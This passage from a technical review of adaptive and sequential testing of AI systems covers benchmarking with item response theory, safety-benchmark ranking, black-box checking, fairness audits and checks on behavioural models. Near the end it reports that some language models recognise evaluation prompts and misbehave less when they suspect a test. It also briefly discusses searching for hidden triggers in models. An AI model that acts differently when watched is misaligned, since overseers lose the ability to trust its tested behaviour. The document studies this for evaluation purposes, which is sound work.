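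A model's estimated ability contains some information that its accuracy leaves out. Two models each answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande benchmark correctly, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on hard items. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande at random into halves and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.981 when models were ranked by ability and 0.943 when they were ranked by accuracy.

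### Models that are still in training

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive testing to follow six language models through their training, testing between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. The system, Fluid Benchmarking, always picks the most informative remaining item and stops after a set number.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Fluid Benchmarking did better on two measures than a random selection with 50 times as many items. A model's rank was a better predictor of its rank on another benchmark that tests the same capability, and its score fluctuated less from one saved version to the next.

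A good fixed selection of items predicted rank nearly as well. With 143 items per benchmark, its predictions were wrong by 8.7 places on average, compared with 8.6 for Fluid Benchmarking. But scores fluctuated less than a third as much with Fluid Benchmarking. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better predictions to item response theory and the steadier scores to adaptive selection. In their simulated training run, the most informative HellaSwag items changed from very easy at the beginning to very hard at the end, so a small fixed selection can't suit every stage.

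### What calibration costs

The figure of 41 items excludes the answers needed to estimate the response curves, a step called calibration. For HellaSwag, Li and colleagues used the answers of 3,467 earlier models to all 5,600 items, about 19.4 million answers.

These answers came from a public leaderboard, so the calibration required no new queries. An evaluator who had to collect them would save about 5,560 answers on each later model and break even after about 3,500 models. The break-even point is close to the number of models used for calibration, because each later model saves almost a full set of answers. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated Fluid Benchmarking on 102 models, so its break-even point is slightly above 102.

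Calibration can also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. The error in estimated accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

### Ranking models by safety

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, extended Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. Here "ability" means a tendency to respond safely, and a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models handle badly. They calibrated the items on some models, ranked ten others, and compared this ranking with the full benchmark's using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

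The table gives the correlation at the number of items where Fluid Benchmarking first reached 0.90. On SafetyBench, it hadn't reached 0.90 when testing stopped after about 3,000 items. The fixed column shows the best of five methods for choosing items in advance, which slightly overstates how well fixed selection performs because an evaluator wouldn't know beforehand which method would do best.

| Benchmark | Total items | Items used | Adaptive | Best fixed | Random |
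|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | About 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six sequentially chosen items reproduced the ranking almost as well as 5,694. But six fixed items did nearly as well, and 38 random ones reached 0.93. Much of the saving is possible because most of the benchmark's items are redundant for ranking models.

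Random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench. On SafetyBench, random selection needed only about 556 items to reach 0.90. This may be because only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench's 11,435 items. With so few models, some items will appear to discriminate well by chance, and an adaptive test will select those items.

A ranking also gives much less information than a description of a model's safety. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six items are too few to show which categories a model handles badly or how often it fails. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend these methods for expensive benchmarks that evaluators will use repeatedly, but say calibration may not be worth the effort for a single evaluation or a short benchmark.

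### Repeating the prompts that are still in doubt

Many systems give different answers to the same prompt, but item response theory usually treats a model's answer to an item as settled once the evaluator has seen it. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a web-searching agent once on 27 questions from the GAIA benchmark, and it answered 17 correctly. Repeated runs suggested that the agent's success rate was above 90% on only about six of the questions.

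Their method estimates how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen threshold. It needs no data from earlier models. For each prompt, it keeps a probability distribution over the unknown success rate and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. If γ is the current probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold, the uncertainty in the total count is

variance = Σ γ(1 − γ)

with the sum running over all the prompts. The next query goes to the prompt whose answer should reduce this variance most.

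Suppose the threshold is 90% and all success rates are equally likely before testing. A prompt with five successes in ten attempts is almost certainly below the threshold, so its γ(1 − γ) is close to zero and further queries on it would be wasted. A prompt with ten successes in ten attempts has only a 69% chance of being above the threshold, so further queries on it are worthwhile.

Kher and colleagues compared this method with giving every prompt the same number of repeats. Both use the same prompts, so the comparison measures the benefit of adaptivity alone. One test estimated the number of MT-Bench's 80 prompts on which a judge would prefer one language model's answer to another's more than 75% of the time. The adaptive method needed less than half as many answers. On GAIA and a set of simulated household tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer.

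The adaptive method had no clear advantage on JailbreakBench (JBB), where the test used 100 harmful requests and a refusal-rate threshold of 95%. The paper attributes this to the model almost always refusing most of these requests, so nearly every prompt needed many repeats to show that its refusal rate exceeded 95%. If every rate is equally likely at the start, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the rate is above the threshold. The adaptive method therefore distributed its queries across the prompts much as equal allocation did.

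With a threshold of 80%, only 13 refusals in a row would be needed. The evaluator could then settle most prompts quickly and use the remaining queries on the few doubtful ones. On the same benchmark, the adaptive method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers with thresholds of 80% or lower.

### Stopping at the first violation

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether a system ever violates a written specification. For example, a network protocol's specification might allow a response only after a request. Black-box checking, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed in 1999, searches for a violation while learning a model of the system.

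A learning program similar to Angluin's L* builds a provisional model with a limited number of states. A model checker then examines every behaviour the model allows, looking for one that breaks the specification. If it finds one, the evaluator gives the real system the sequence of inputs that led to the violation. If the system also breaks the specification, the search is over. Otherwise the provisional model was wrong, and the learning program uses the sequence to correct it. If the model checker finds no violation, the evaluator tests the model against the system, and the learning program uses any disagreement to improve the model.

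*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested black-box checking on 77 simulated systems based on real protocol software and industrial controllers, none of them a trained network. When a system violated its specification and a complete model of it could be learned, the method found the violation with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn that model.

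Someone who stops at the first violation knows only one sequence of inputs that causes a fault, while learning the complete model makes it possible to predict the answer to any sequence. Both procedures choose their queries sequentially, so the 3.4% measures the benefit of asking a narrower question and checking for the answer along the way. One of the industrial controllers has 3,966 states, but provisional models averaging 29 states were enough to find violations of five of its 17 requirements.

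Most of the saving came from testing provisional models less. Black-box checking used 27.2% of the queries needed to build the models, but only 1.9% of those needed to test them. If a system satisfies its specification, there is no violation to stop at, so this saving disappears.

Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a more conventional method that generates tests from the specification without learning a model. Both methods search for violations, so this comparison is a fairer measure of how much learning a model during testing helps. On a subset of the systems, black-box checking found every violation, using 260 queries on average. The conventional method found about 70% of them, and those it found took 1,498 tests on average.

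### Testing only what an update may have changed

An evaluator who already has a correct model of an agent can ask an even narrower question after the agent is updated, which is what parts of the model are now wrong. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) call this differential assessment in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*. As described in the previous section, their method for planning agents tests only the preconditions and effects in the old model that seem to have changed, based on a recording of the updated agent.

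Their example is a rover that could collect a rock sample when its battery was at least half charged. After an update, it needs a full battery to do so.

New abilities are easier to detect than lost ones. If the rover does something that is impossible under the old model, the recording reveals the change. But a recording of successful actions doesn't show what the rover can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues therefore require agents to take the shortest route to their goal while being recorded. If the old model predicts a shorter route than the rover took, the rover has probably lost an ability that route depended on.

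The method was tested on six simulated environments, with one recording of ten actions for each. The numbers of queries below are for three of those environments, with half of the model's entries changed.

| Environment | Entries in the model | Queries starting from nothing | Queries starting from the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

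Both columns give the number of queries needed to reach the same accuracy, which was not always 100%. The method doesn't test an entry unless the recording suggests that it has changed, so it can miss changes. Starting from nothing takes longer but eventually corrects every entry. The method works only for agents whose instructions always have the same effects and whose surroundings are fully observable.

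### Which of two versions is better?

A developer deciding whether to release a new version may only need to know whether it is better than the old one, not either version's exact score. If both versions answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one version gets right help show which is better. The developer can use Wald's sequential test, described earlier, to decide when they have seen enough of these questions.

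Suppose one hypothesis is that the new version wins 60% of the disagreements, and the other is that the old version does. Each disagreement then multiplies the odds for the winner's hypothesis by 1.5. The odds pass 99 to 1 once one version is 12 wins ahead. The table shows how long this takes if the versions disagree on a tenth of the questions.

| Share of disagreements that the new version really wins | Average disagreements before stopping | Average questions |
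|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 200 |
| 60% | 59 | 590 |
| 50% | 144 | 1,440 |

A fixed test with the same error rate at 60% needs about 1,400 questions. The sequential test needs a seventh as many when one version is much better, but saves nothing on average when the two are equally good. In that case it still picks a winner, but the pick is no better than a coin toss. A developer can avoid this by capping the number of questions and leaving the comparison undecided if the test reaches the cap.

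*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, also warns that comparing closely matched models may require almost the full benchmark. It describes rules that stop testing when a score, a rank or the difference between two models is precise enough. Some rules allow checks only after planned stages, while others, including those based on e-values (a measure of evidence that allows repeated checking), allow a check after every answer.

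Two systems are harder to compare when they answer different questions, or the same questions a different number of times, because part of the difference in their scores may come from the choice of questions. Kher and colleagues avoid this by choosing each question for how much it should improve the two performance estimates combined, then sending it to both systems. In a simulation where each system answered half as many questions as the benchmark contained, this rule identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% when questions were taken in a fixed order.

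### Waiting, and comparing different tests

An evaluator can send a fixed set of questions all at once, but in a sequential test they have to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Ling and colleagues count this delay among the main practical drawbacks of adaptive evaluation. If each item is a task that takes an agent an hour, 41 adaptive items take 41 hours, while a random set of 140 could finish in one hour if the evaluator had enough computers to run them all at once. Choosing the items in batches shortens the wait but makes less use of earlier answers.

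Ling and colleagues also point out that adaptive tests are harder to compare and replicate because they give different systems different questions. In the ATLAS adaptive test, two models typically had only 11% to 23% of their items in common. A developer who disputes a result can't just compare the answers, because the scores depend on the estimated difficulty of items that the other model wasn't given. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete record of the questions each system received. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend using a fixed selection when comparing models directly matters more than gaining a little more accuracy.

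## When does sequential testing save nothing, or mislead?

Sequential testing saves queries only if earlier answers help the investigator choose the next query. They helped little on the JBB refusal prompts, because nearly every prompt needed the same number of repeats, and in some cases they can't help at all. If the investigator's assumptions are wrong, choosing queries based on earlier answers can lead the investigator away from the inputs that would reveal the mistake.

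### One accepted form in a million

If the screening system accepts only one of its 1,048,576 forms, and the investigator has no example of an accepted form, each rejection rules out just one candidate. After 10,000 rejections, the other 1,038,576 forms are still equally likely to be the accepted one, and testing any of them has the same expected information gain, about 0.00002 bits. Finding the accepted form therefore takes about 524,000 queries on average, whether the investigator plans the order beforehand, adapts it to the results or picks forms at random without repeats.

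The same difficulty arises with combination locks, where the input is a sequence, and with trained networks that have a rare behaviour whose trigger nobody knows. If the trigger could be any ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion candidates. More triggers shorten the search, but the order of the queries still makes no difference. With 100 accepted forms scattered at random, the investigator finds the first after about 10,400 queries on average, whatever order they try the forms in. Earlier answers become useful only if the accepted forms resemble one another, so that finding one helps to find the rest.

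Sequential tests also become useful if a near miss looks different from a complete miss. If the screening system reported how many of the 20 features matched its one accepted form, 21 queries would be enough, one for a starting form and one for each changed feature. Similarly, an investigator looking for a hidden trigger in a language model may learn more from the probabilities of its answers than from the answers alone if part of the trigger slightly raises the probability of the unusual answer, which is not guaranteed.

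The star number, described earlier, measures this difficulty for a whole hypothesis class. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a version of it to prove a lower bound on the number of queries auditors need to compare a system's treatment of several groups. Ignoring constants, the bound is the smaller of the star number and 1/(2ε), where ε is the error the auditors accept. At 1% error, 1/(2ε) is only 50, because an auditor who accepts that much error can ignore most isolated exceptions.

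### Guarantees that must survive a later change

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an auditor who wants an estimate of a model's demographic parity that will stay nearly right even if the company replaces the model after the audit. The company can switch to any model in the same hypothesis class that repeats every answer the auditor has already seen, even if its other answers differ. Demographic parity here is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

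Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that sequential testing can't strengthen this guarantee if the class can fit any pattern of answers. They look at all the models that agree with the answers so far and calculate the range between the largest and smallest differences in acceptance. For groups A and B,

range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

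Before any tests, the difference can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the range is 2. Suppose there are 1,000 possible applicants, 300 in group A and 700 in group B. Testing 10% of each group reduces the range to 1.8. Using the same 100 tests on group A alone reduces it to 1.67, because each test covers a larger share of a smaller group. The auditor can decide to test only group A in advance and pick the 100 people at random. The formula for the range doesn't include the system's answers, so waiting for them can't improve the choice.

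This is because, in an unrestricted class of models, testing an applicant settles only that applicant's verdict. The class therefore always contains two extreme models that agree with every tested answer. One accepts all untested members of group A and rejects all untested members of group B, and the other does the opposite.

The theorem assumes a finite number of inputs, yes-or-no answers, and an auditor who knows which group each input belongs to. It also applies to an auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class, since that auditor can't exclude any function. Godinot and colleagues extend their argument to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs while remaining accurate on the rest, and conclude that auditors can't test today's large models more efficiently than by random sampling. This conclusion is less secure than the theorem, because for these models they prove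 only a minimum for the range and don't prove that random sampling reaches it.

Estimating the current difference between two groups takes far fewer queries than guaranteeing a result that also covers later changes to the system. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the system rejects everyone in one group and can accept or reject members of the other in any pattern. If the second group has a million members, 24 random queries are enough to estimate the difference to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. A guarantee that covers later changes takes 500,000 queries.

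The same example shows that random choice can beat sequential choice even when the system never changes. For any deterministic rule that chooses each query based on the earlier answers, there are two systems that reject everyone the auditor asks about in the first 500,000 queries. One accepts everyone else, and the other rejects them too. The auditor can't tell these systems apart from those answers, so a deterministic rule needs at least about 500,000 queries to be reliable for every system. Random selection is reliable with 24 queries because, for any fixed system, most random samples are representative.

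### Capacity and the difficulty of an audit

Most model classes can't fit every pattern of answers, which can make an audit much easier. Godinot and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary, a model that stores verdicts for a limited number of people and rejects everyone else. With 300 people in group A, 700 in group B and room for ten entries, the possible differences between the groups' acceptance rates span a range of only 0.05 before the auditor has tested anyone. With room for 500 entries, the range is 1.71. In their simulation, the advantage of the best possible set of queries over a random one shrank as the dictionary's memory grew.

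They then measured how capacity relates to audit difficulty in ordinary machine-learning models. The three data sets covered 395 students' exam results, 6,172 records from COMPAS and 22,268 adults' incomes. They tried 500 combinations of settings across linear classifiers, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They measured each combination's capacity by how well it could fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity), and its audit difficulty by the range that remained after a random audit of 10% of the data.

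Audit difficulty rose with capacity on all three data sets. On the student and income data, the most flexible models came close to the maximum range of 2. On COMPAS, no model's capacity exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was smaller. On the two larger data sets, the settings that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and left a range near zero, so a model chosen for its accuracy may be easy to audit. All these audits used random sampling, so the experiments don't measure how much a sequential audit would have reduced the range. They also included no large neural networks.

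Yan and Zhang show how many queries a sequential audit can save when the class is narrow. They consider linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and accept if the total is high enough, and assume that each group's features follow a known normal distribution. Their method uses bisection along one feature at a time to find where the verdict changes, then calculates the acceptance rate from those points. The number of queries is roughly proportional to the number of features, d, whereas random sampling needs about 1/ε² queries regardless of d. An auditor can use whichever method needs fewer queries, and Yan and Zhang prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no auditor can do better than the smaller of d and 1/ε².

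The table applies their formula to one group's acceptance rate in a system with 20 features. The figures for random sampling come from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence.

| Acceptable error | Sequential method | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 435 queries | About 185 queries |
| 1 percentage point | About 550 queries | About 18,400 queries |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 660 queries | About 1.8 million queries |

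For a rough estimate, random sampling needs fewer queries than the sequential method, even though the auditor knows the correct hypothesis class. For a precise estimate, the sequential method needs far fewer, but only because the classifier really is linear. Yan and Zhang also prove that, for any hypothesis class whose VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there is some system and distribution of inputs for which even the best auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. In that case, random sampling is close to the best possible method.

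### When finding the best query is too hard

Even when a good sequence of queries exists, the auditor may be unable to find it. Yan and Zhang define the best deterministic audit by working backwards from its end. If V is the set of models that still fit the answers,

Cost(V) = 0 if the models in V agree closely enough on the difference in acceptance

Cost(V) = 1 + the minimum, over queries x, of the maximum, over answers y, of Cost(the models in V that give y to x)

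The auditor assumes each answer will be the least helpful possible and picks the query that leaves the shortest audit in that case. This method takes account of every later query, unlike maximising expected information gain one step at a time. However, it requires searching through all the ways the audit could continue. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are about 10^30 ordered lists of ten queries.

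Yan and Zhang prove that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can approximate the number of queries in the shortest audit to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H| for every class. For the 3.5 billion conjunctions in the screening example, that factor is about 6.6. So if the assumption is true, no efficient program can plan the shortest audit of every system. Some classes are still easy to plan for. For a cut-off, bisection finds the best query with almost no computing.

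As a practical substitute, they propose a randomised algorithm that needs more queries than the optimum by logarithmic factors. It repeatedly fits models to the answers so far, looking for two that agree on all the tested inputs but differ in demographic parity. Godinot and colleagues object that it requires training too many copies of a large model, and that an auditor can't calculate the likely saving in advance because it depends on the optimal number of queries, which is intractable to compute.

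### When every hypothesis is wrong

Sequential testing can also quickly leave an investigator confident in the wrong model. Suppose the investigator believes that a system accepts every score at or above some cut-off between 1 and 1,024. In fact, it accepts scores from 300 to 600, rejects those from 601 to 899, and accepts those from 900 upwards.

Bisection starts at 512, which the system accepts, and never tests a higher score, because every cut-off that fits this answer predicts acceptance above 512. After ten tests, the investigator concludes the cut-off is 300. That cut-off agrees with every answer, but the model is wrong on 29% of scores. The hypothesis class excluded the true rule, so the investigator had no reason to test the scores that would have revealed it.

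Éltető and colleagues warn that this kind of misspecification can cause a vicious cycle, in which a wrong model leads to irrelevant experiments and the resulting data fail to correct it. Random sampling can't correct a poor hypothesis class either, but it still includes inputs where the model is wrong, so the investigator has a chance to notice the error.

### Simulated scientists who experiment at random

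Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman simulated a community of scientists to test whether theories are a good guide to choosing experiments. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), each simulated scientist gathered data from an artificial world, formed a theory, and shared observations and theories with the others. The world consisted of several overlapping clusters of data. Each theory was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses observations and then tries to reconstruct them.

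The scientists chose experiments in one of five ways: to confirm their theory, to falsify it, to settle a disagreement between theories, to look for something new, or at random. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), which discusses an early version of the work, gives an example of random choice in research on charts. A researcher would pick the types of chart, the reading task and the kind of data at random, instead of testing a hunch about which charts people read best.

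*Against theory-motivated data collection in science*, a conference abstract on the project, reports that scientists who experimented at random developed the most accurate theories. Those who used the other four strategies developed theories that explained their own data well but badly misrepresented the artificial world as a whole. They had collected a narrower range of data and so met fewer observations that could contradict their theories. In her talk *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, Dubova also compared the strategies in different contexts, at different times and with prior knowledge. She told the Santa Fe Institute that it is too early for human scientists to abandon carefully designed experiments.

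In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023) suspected that this artificial world was too unlike real research. They replaced it with four established models of human behaviour, which covered sorting objects into categories, choosing between gambles, switching between tasks, and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. They also replaced the autoencoders with logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting probabilities. The program fitted a regression to the data, chose ten new experimental conditions, observed the simulated person's responses, and refitted the regression.

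| Strategy | Conditions that it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any, with equal probability |
| Novelty | Those furthest from the conditions tested so far |
| Least confident | Those where the predicted probability is closest to 50% |
| Model comparison | Those where regressions with and without interactions between factors disagree most |
| Falsification | Those where a small neural network predicts the regression's largest errors |

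Each run began with ten evenly spaced conditions and continued for 50 cycles, for a total of 510 observations. There were 400 runs, 20 for each pairing of a strategy and a simulated person. Musslick and colleagues measured the final regression's mean squared error on every possible condition, including those the program had not tested.

Random selection did better than the other strategies in most comparisons. On the categorisation task, no strategy was significantly better than random selection, and falsification and model comparison were significantly worse. On the Stroop task, novelty did about as well as random selection, and the other three strategies did worse. But on choices between gambles, falsification was significantly better than random selection. Musslick and colleagues say the model-driven strategies did poorly because they concentrated on a narrow part of the possible conditions.

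These simulations are stronger evidence against trusting a single model than against sequential testing in general. In Musslick and colleagues' study, the least-confident strategy selects conditions where the model's prediction is near 50%, which wastes queries wherever 50% is correct. The model comparison strategy uses only two hypotheses, which differ in one respect and can share every other mistake. None of the strategies calculated expected information gain over a varied set of hypotheses. The measure also somewhat favoured random selection, because it weighted all conditions equally and random selection sampled them equally. An investigator who cares mainly about a small set of conditions might rank the strategies differently.

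The results are compatible with Hanneke's proof, described earlier, that active learning can help even when the class of candidate rules lacks the true one, because the proof concerns methods designed for that possibility.

### Diverse hypotheses, random tests and new classes

Éltető and colleagues cite both sets of simulations as a reason to use a varied set of hypotheses, which are less likely to all share the same error. Their ATLAS theory learner used such a set and needed far fewer experiments than random selection, but that test doesn't show what would have happened if every network had been unsuitable. Variety helps only where the hypotheses make different predictions. In the cut-off example, adding a thousand more cut-offs wouldn't give the investigator a reason to test a score of 700.

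Reserving some queries for random inputs protects against mistakes that all the hypotheses share. If the investigator follows the ten bisection tests with ten random scores, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fall in the rejected band from 601 to 899 and contradict the model. These 20 tests are still far fewer than the 1,023 a fixed design needs to identify a cut-off. However, narrow exceptions remain hard to find, since ten random tests would miss a band of ten scores about 91% of the time.

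Once a test contradicts every hypothesis, the investigator has to revise the class of hypotheses, for instance by allowing several accepted bands instead of one cut-off. The language-model systems described earlier automate this step by proposing new equations when the old ones predict badly. A wider class needs more data, and the earlier tests may supply little of it. Nine of the ten scores tested by bisection lie between 256 and 384, so they give almost no information about where the other bands begin and end.

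### Twenty questions with nature

The psychologist Allen Newell raised a different objection in 1973. He complained that researchers in his field kept posing either-or questions, such as whether the mind processes items one at a time or all at once, as if playing twenty questions with nature. They answered many of these questions but got no closer to a theory that combined the answers.

In the game, as in bisection, the answers can be combined because each one divides the same list of possibilities. But suppose separate experiments show that an image classifier relies more on texture than on shape, more on the object than on its background, and more on colour than on outline. An investigator still can't predict from these results what it will do with a picture in which texture and background suggest one object while shape and colour suggest another. Each experiment compared two cues with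 the others held fixed, and the result may depend on how they were fixed.

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues argue in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* that the social and behavioural sciences still have this problem, and propose integrative experiment design as a remedy. Researchers first define a space of possible experiments on a question by listing the ways they could differ, such as the task, the participants and the incentives. They then sample experiments from across this space and judge theories by how well they predict results throughout it, including for experiments nobody has run yet.

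For the image classifier, the space might include the strength of each cue, the size of the object and the lighting. Ten such factors with five settings each give almost 10 million possible pictures, so the investigator still has to choose which to test and can do so sequentially. Newell's objection therefore concerns what the hypotheses should be. Sequential testing can build a theory if each hypothesis predicts the outcome of every experiment in the space, but not if each is only one side of a separate two-way question. Integrative design is itself limited to the factors that researchers have thought to list.

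### Systems that change, remember or recognise a test

Sequential testing is especially vulnerable to a change in the system, because an early answer decides where all the later tests go. Suppose a system's cut-off is 500 when the investigator begins bisection. The system accepts the first score, 512, so the investigator rules out any higher cut-off. The owner then raises the cut-off to 600. The system rejects the next nine scores, all below 512, and the investigator concludes that the cut-off is 512. No answer contradicts this conclusion, although it was never correct. Tests spread across the whole scale would be more likely to expose the change, for example if the system accepted 550 early and rejected 580 later.

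Repeating the first query at the end would reveal this particular change and require only one more test. This precaution matters in practice because online services change constantly and mostly keep no record of the changes, as Godinot and colleagues note. A single random error can mislead the search as much as a change can. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the investigator doesn't repeat any query, all ten answers in a bisection are correct only 35% of the time.

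Sequential testing can mislead when the system remembers earlier queries. Suppose an evaluator gives an assistant a harder question after each correct answer, and the assistant keeps notes that help it with later questions. The hardest questions tend to come last, when the assistant has had the most practice, so the evaluator can't easily separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of practice. If the evaluator instead asks a fixed set of questions in random order, difficulty is unrelated to practice, and the evaluator can estimate the effect of each. Resetting the assistant before every question also avoids the problem, if the owner allows it.

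Some systems may behave differently because they recognise a test. Since 2025, researchers have reported that some language models can often distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use, and that in some experiments models misbehaved less when their written reasoning mentioned a possible test. If a model's behaviour depends on this distinction, the investigator's queries all sample its behaviour under test. More such queries make the behavioural model more accurate for tests but not for ordinary use.

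Sequential testing could make this problem worse, because a series of near-identical inputs on either side of a suspected boundary looks less like ordinary use than a random sample of real requests does. Where privacy rules and the owner permit it, an investigator can compare the model's predictions with records of the system's answers to real users. These records are a passive sample, so detecting a rare difference can take many observations, but they include the conditions that the test queries left out.

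## How can one tell whether a behavioural model found by sequential testing is right?

A sequential search ends with a behavioural model that fits the answers the investigator collected. This fit proves the model right only if the hypothesis class contains the true rule and the answers are reliable, as when bisection eliminates every cut-off but one. An investigator who isn't sure of these conditions needs more evidence, usually from new queries that weren't used in the search.

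### Why the search data are not enough

A sequential search chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so its queries are not a random sample of the system's inputs. Suppose an investigator looking for mistakes sends 100 prompts and gets 40 wrong answers. The system may still be right 99% of the time in ordinary use, because the investigator kept returning to the kinds of prompt that had already caused mistakes. The same bias can make a bad model look good. The cut-off of 300 in the previous section agreed with every query but was wrong on 29% of scores.

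A search also tests many hypotheses, and some may fit by luck. Researchers often check for this with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the proposed behaviour doesn't exist. If an investigator tests one nonexistent behaviour and accepts any p-value up to 0.05 as proof, the risk of a false finding is 5%. If they independently test 20 nonexistent behaviours, the risk of at least one false finding is 64%.

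Stopping when the results look favourable also raises the risk of a false finding. If the investigator recalculates the p-value after each of ten equal batches of queries and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or lower, the chance of detecting a given behaviour that does not exist rises from 5% to about 19%.

### Held-out cases

The usual check is a holdout, a set of cases that the investigator keeps out of the search and uses to test the final model. A holdout loses its value if the investigator keeps revising the model until it passes. If 1,000 models answer yes or no at random, the best will get about 55% of 1,000 held-out cases right.

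*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to use the same held-out cases repeatedly. The investigator can use the other data freely but can consult the holdout only through a program that limits what its answers reveal. If the program answers ten yes-or-no questions, there are at most 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, so the answers can lead to at most 1,024 different final models. By the bound for noisy answers given earlier, about 2,000 held-out cases are then enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the final model's true error is at most five percentage points above its error on the holdout. The same guarantee for a single model checked once takes about 600 cases.

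*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts the answers to yes or no. It recommends forming hypotheses on one set of data, by any method, and confirming them on the holdout before publication. An investigator who can still query the system needs such methods less, because new queries provide new held-out cases.

### Agreement with every observation

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to agree with every observation of the system so far. This standard comes from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must account for what people can observe but need not be true of what they can't. The paper's "scientific theory" of a system therefore makes no claim about the system's hidden reasoning. It consists of the stored observations, a stated hypothesis class, a model that fits every observation, a procedure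 for repairing the model when a new observation contradicts it, and documentation that lets outsiders check all of this.

Their example is a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes by age, using seven measurements. They model it with a program called the Constructive Box Theoriser (CoBoT). Each of its boxes specifies a range for up to three measurements and the class of every abalone within those ranges. CoBoT processes one abalone at a time:

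1. It uses LIME, the explanation program described earlier, to find up to three measurements that contributed most to the network's answer. If that combination of measurements is new, CoBoT creates a box for it.
2. If boxes for the combination exist but the abalone lies outside all of them, CoBoT tries to enlarge a box of the right class without contradicting earlier observations. If it can't, it creates a new box.
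3. If the abalone lies in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves the box and moves its observations to other boxes, creating new ones where necessary.

Two abalone may match on every chosen measurement but belong to different classes. No set of boxes can then separate them, so CoBoT allows one more measurement per box and rebuilds the whole model.

After 4,177 observations, the model had 20 boxes covering 16 combinations of measurements. Only 187 of the observations (4.5%) had required an update. The network classified only 64% of abalone correctly in validation, and the model reproduces the network's mistakes, as a faithful model should.

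The count of 4,177 leaves out most of the queries, because LIME also tested 5,000 altered copies of each abalone, which took about 21 million more queries. CoBoT also needs LIME to decide which boxes apply to a new abalone, so its model can't predict the network's answer without querying the network.

### What each standard misses

A model that agrees with past observations may not agree with the next one, and Müller and colleagues don't claim that it will. A list of all 4,177 answers would meet their standard but couldn't be used to predict a new observation.

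A description of twenty boxes is much shorter than such a list, which is some evidence that the boxes describe a real pattern. If each box takes about 80 bits to write down, the model takes 1,600 bits. For a random sample of 4,177 abalone, the passive bound then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the model is wrong on at most 27% of cases, though the true error is probably much lower.

The record of updates gives a better estimate of fidelity, because CoBoT tested its current model on each abalone before using that abalone for any revision. If the abalone arrived in random order, the share that required no update (95.5%) is an estimate of the average fidelity of all the successive versions. The same share among only the most recent abalone would be a better guide to the latest version.

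The standard is also impossible to meet if the system gives different answers to the same input, unless the model predicts probabilities instead of single answers. Müller and colleagues assume the system is fixed and suggest building a new theory for each new version.

Fidelity on fresh cases from a stated distribution supports predictions about other cases from it. But a model with 99% fidelity may still contradict an answer the investigator already has. If that answer is the rejection of an applicant who has asked for an explanation, the disagreement may matter more than the model's average fidelity. An investigator can meet both standards by first repairing the model until it fits every known answer and then testing it on fresh cases.

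### Severe testing

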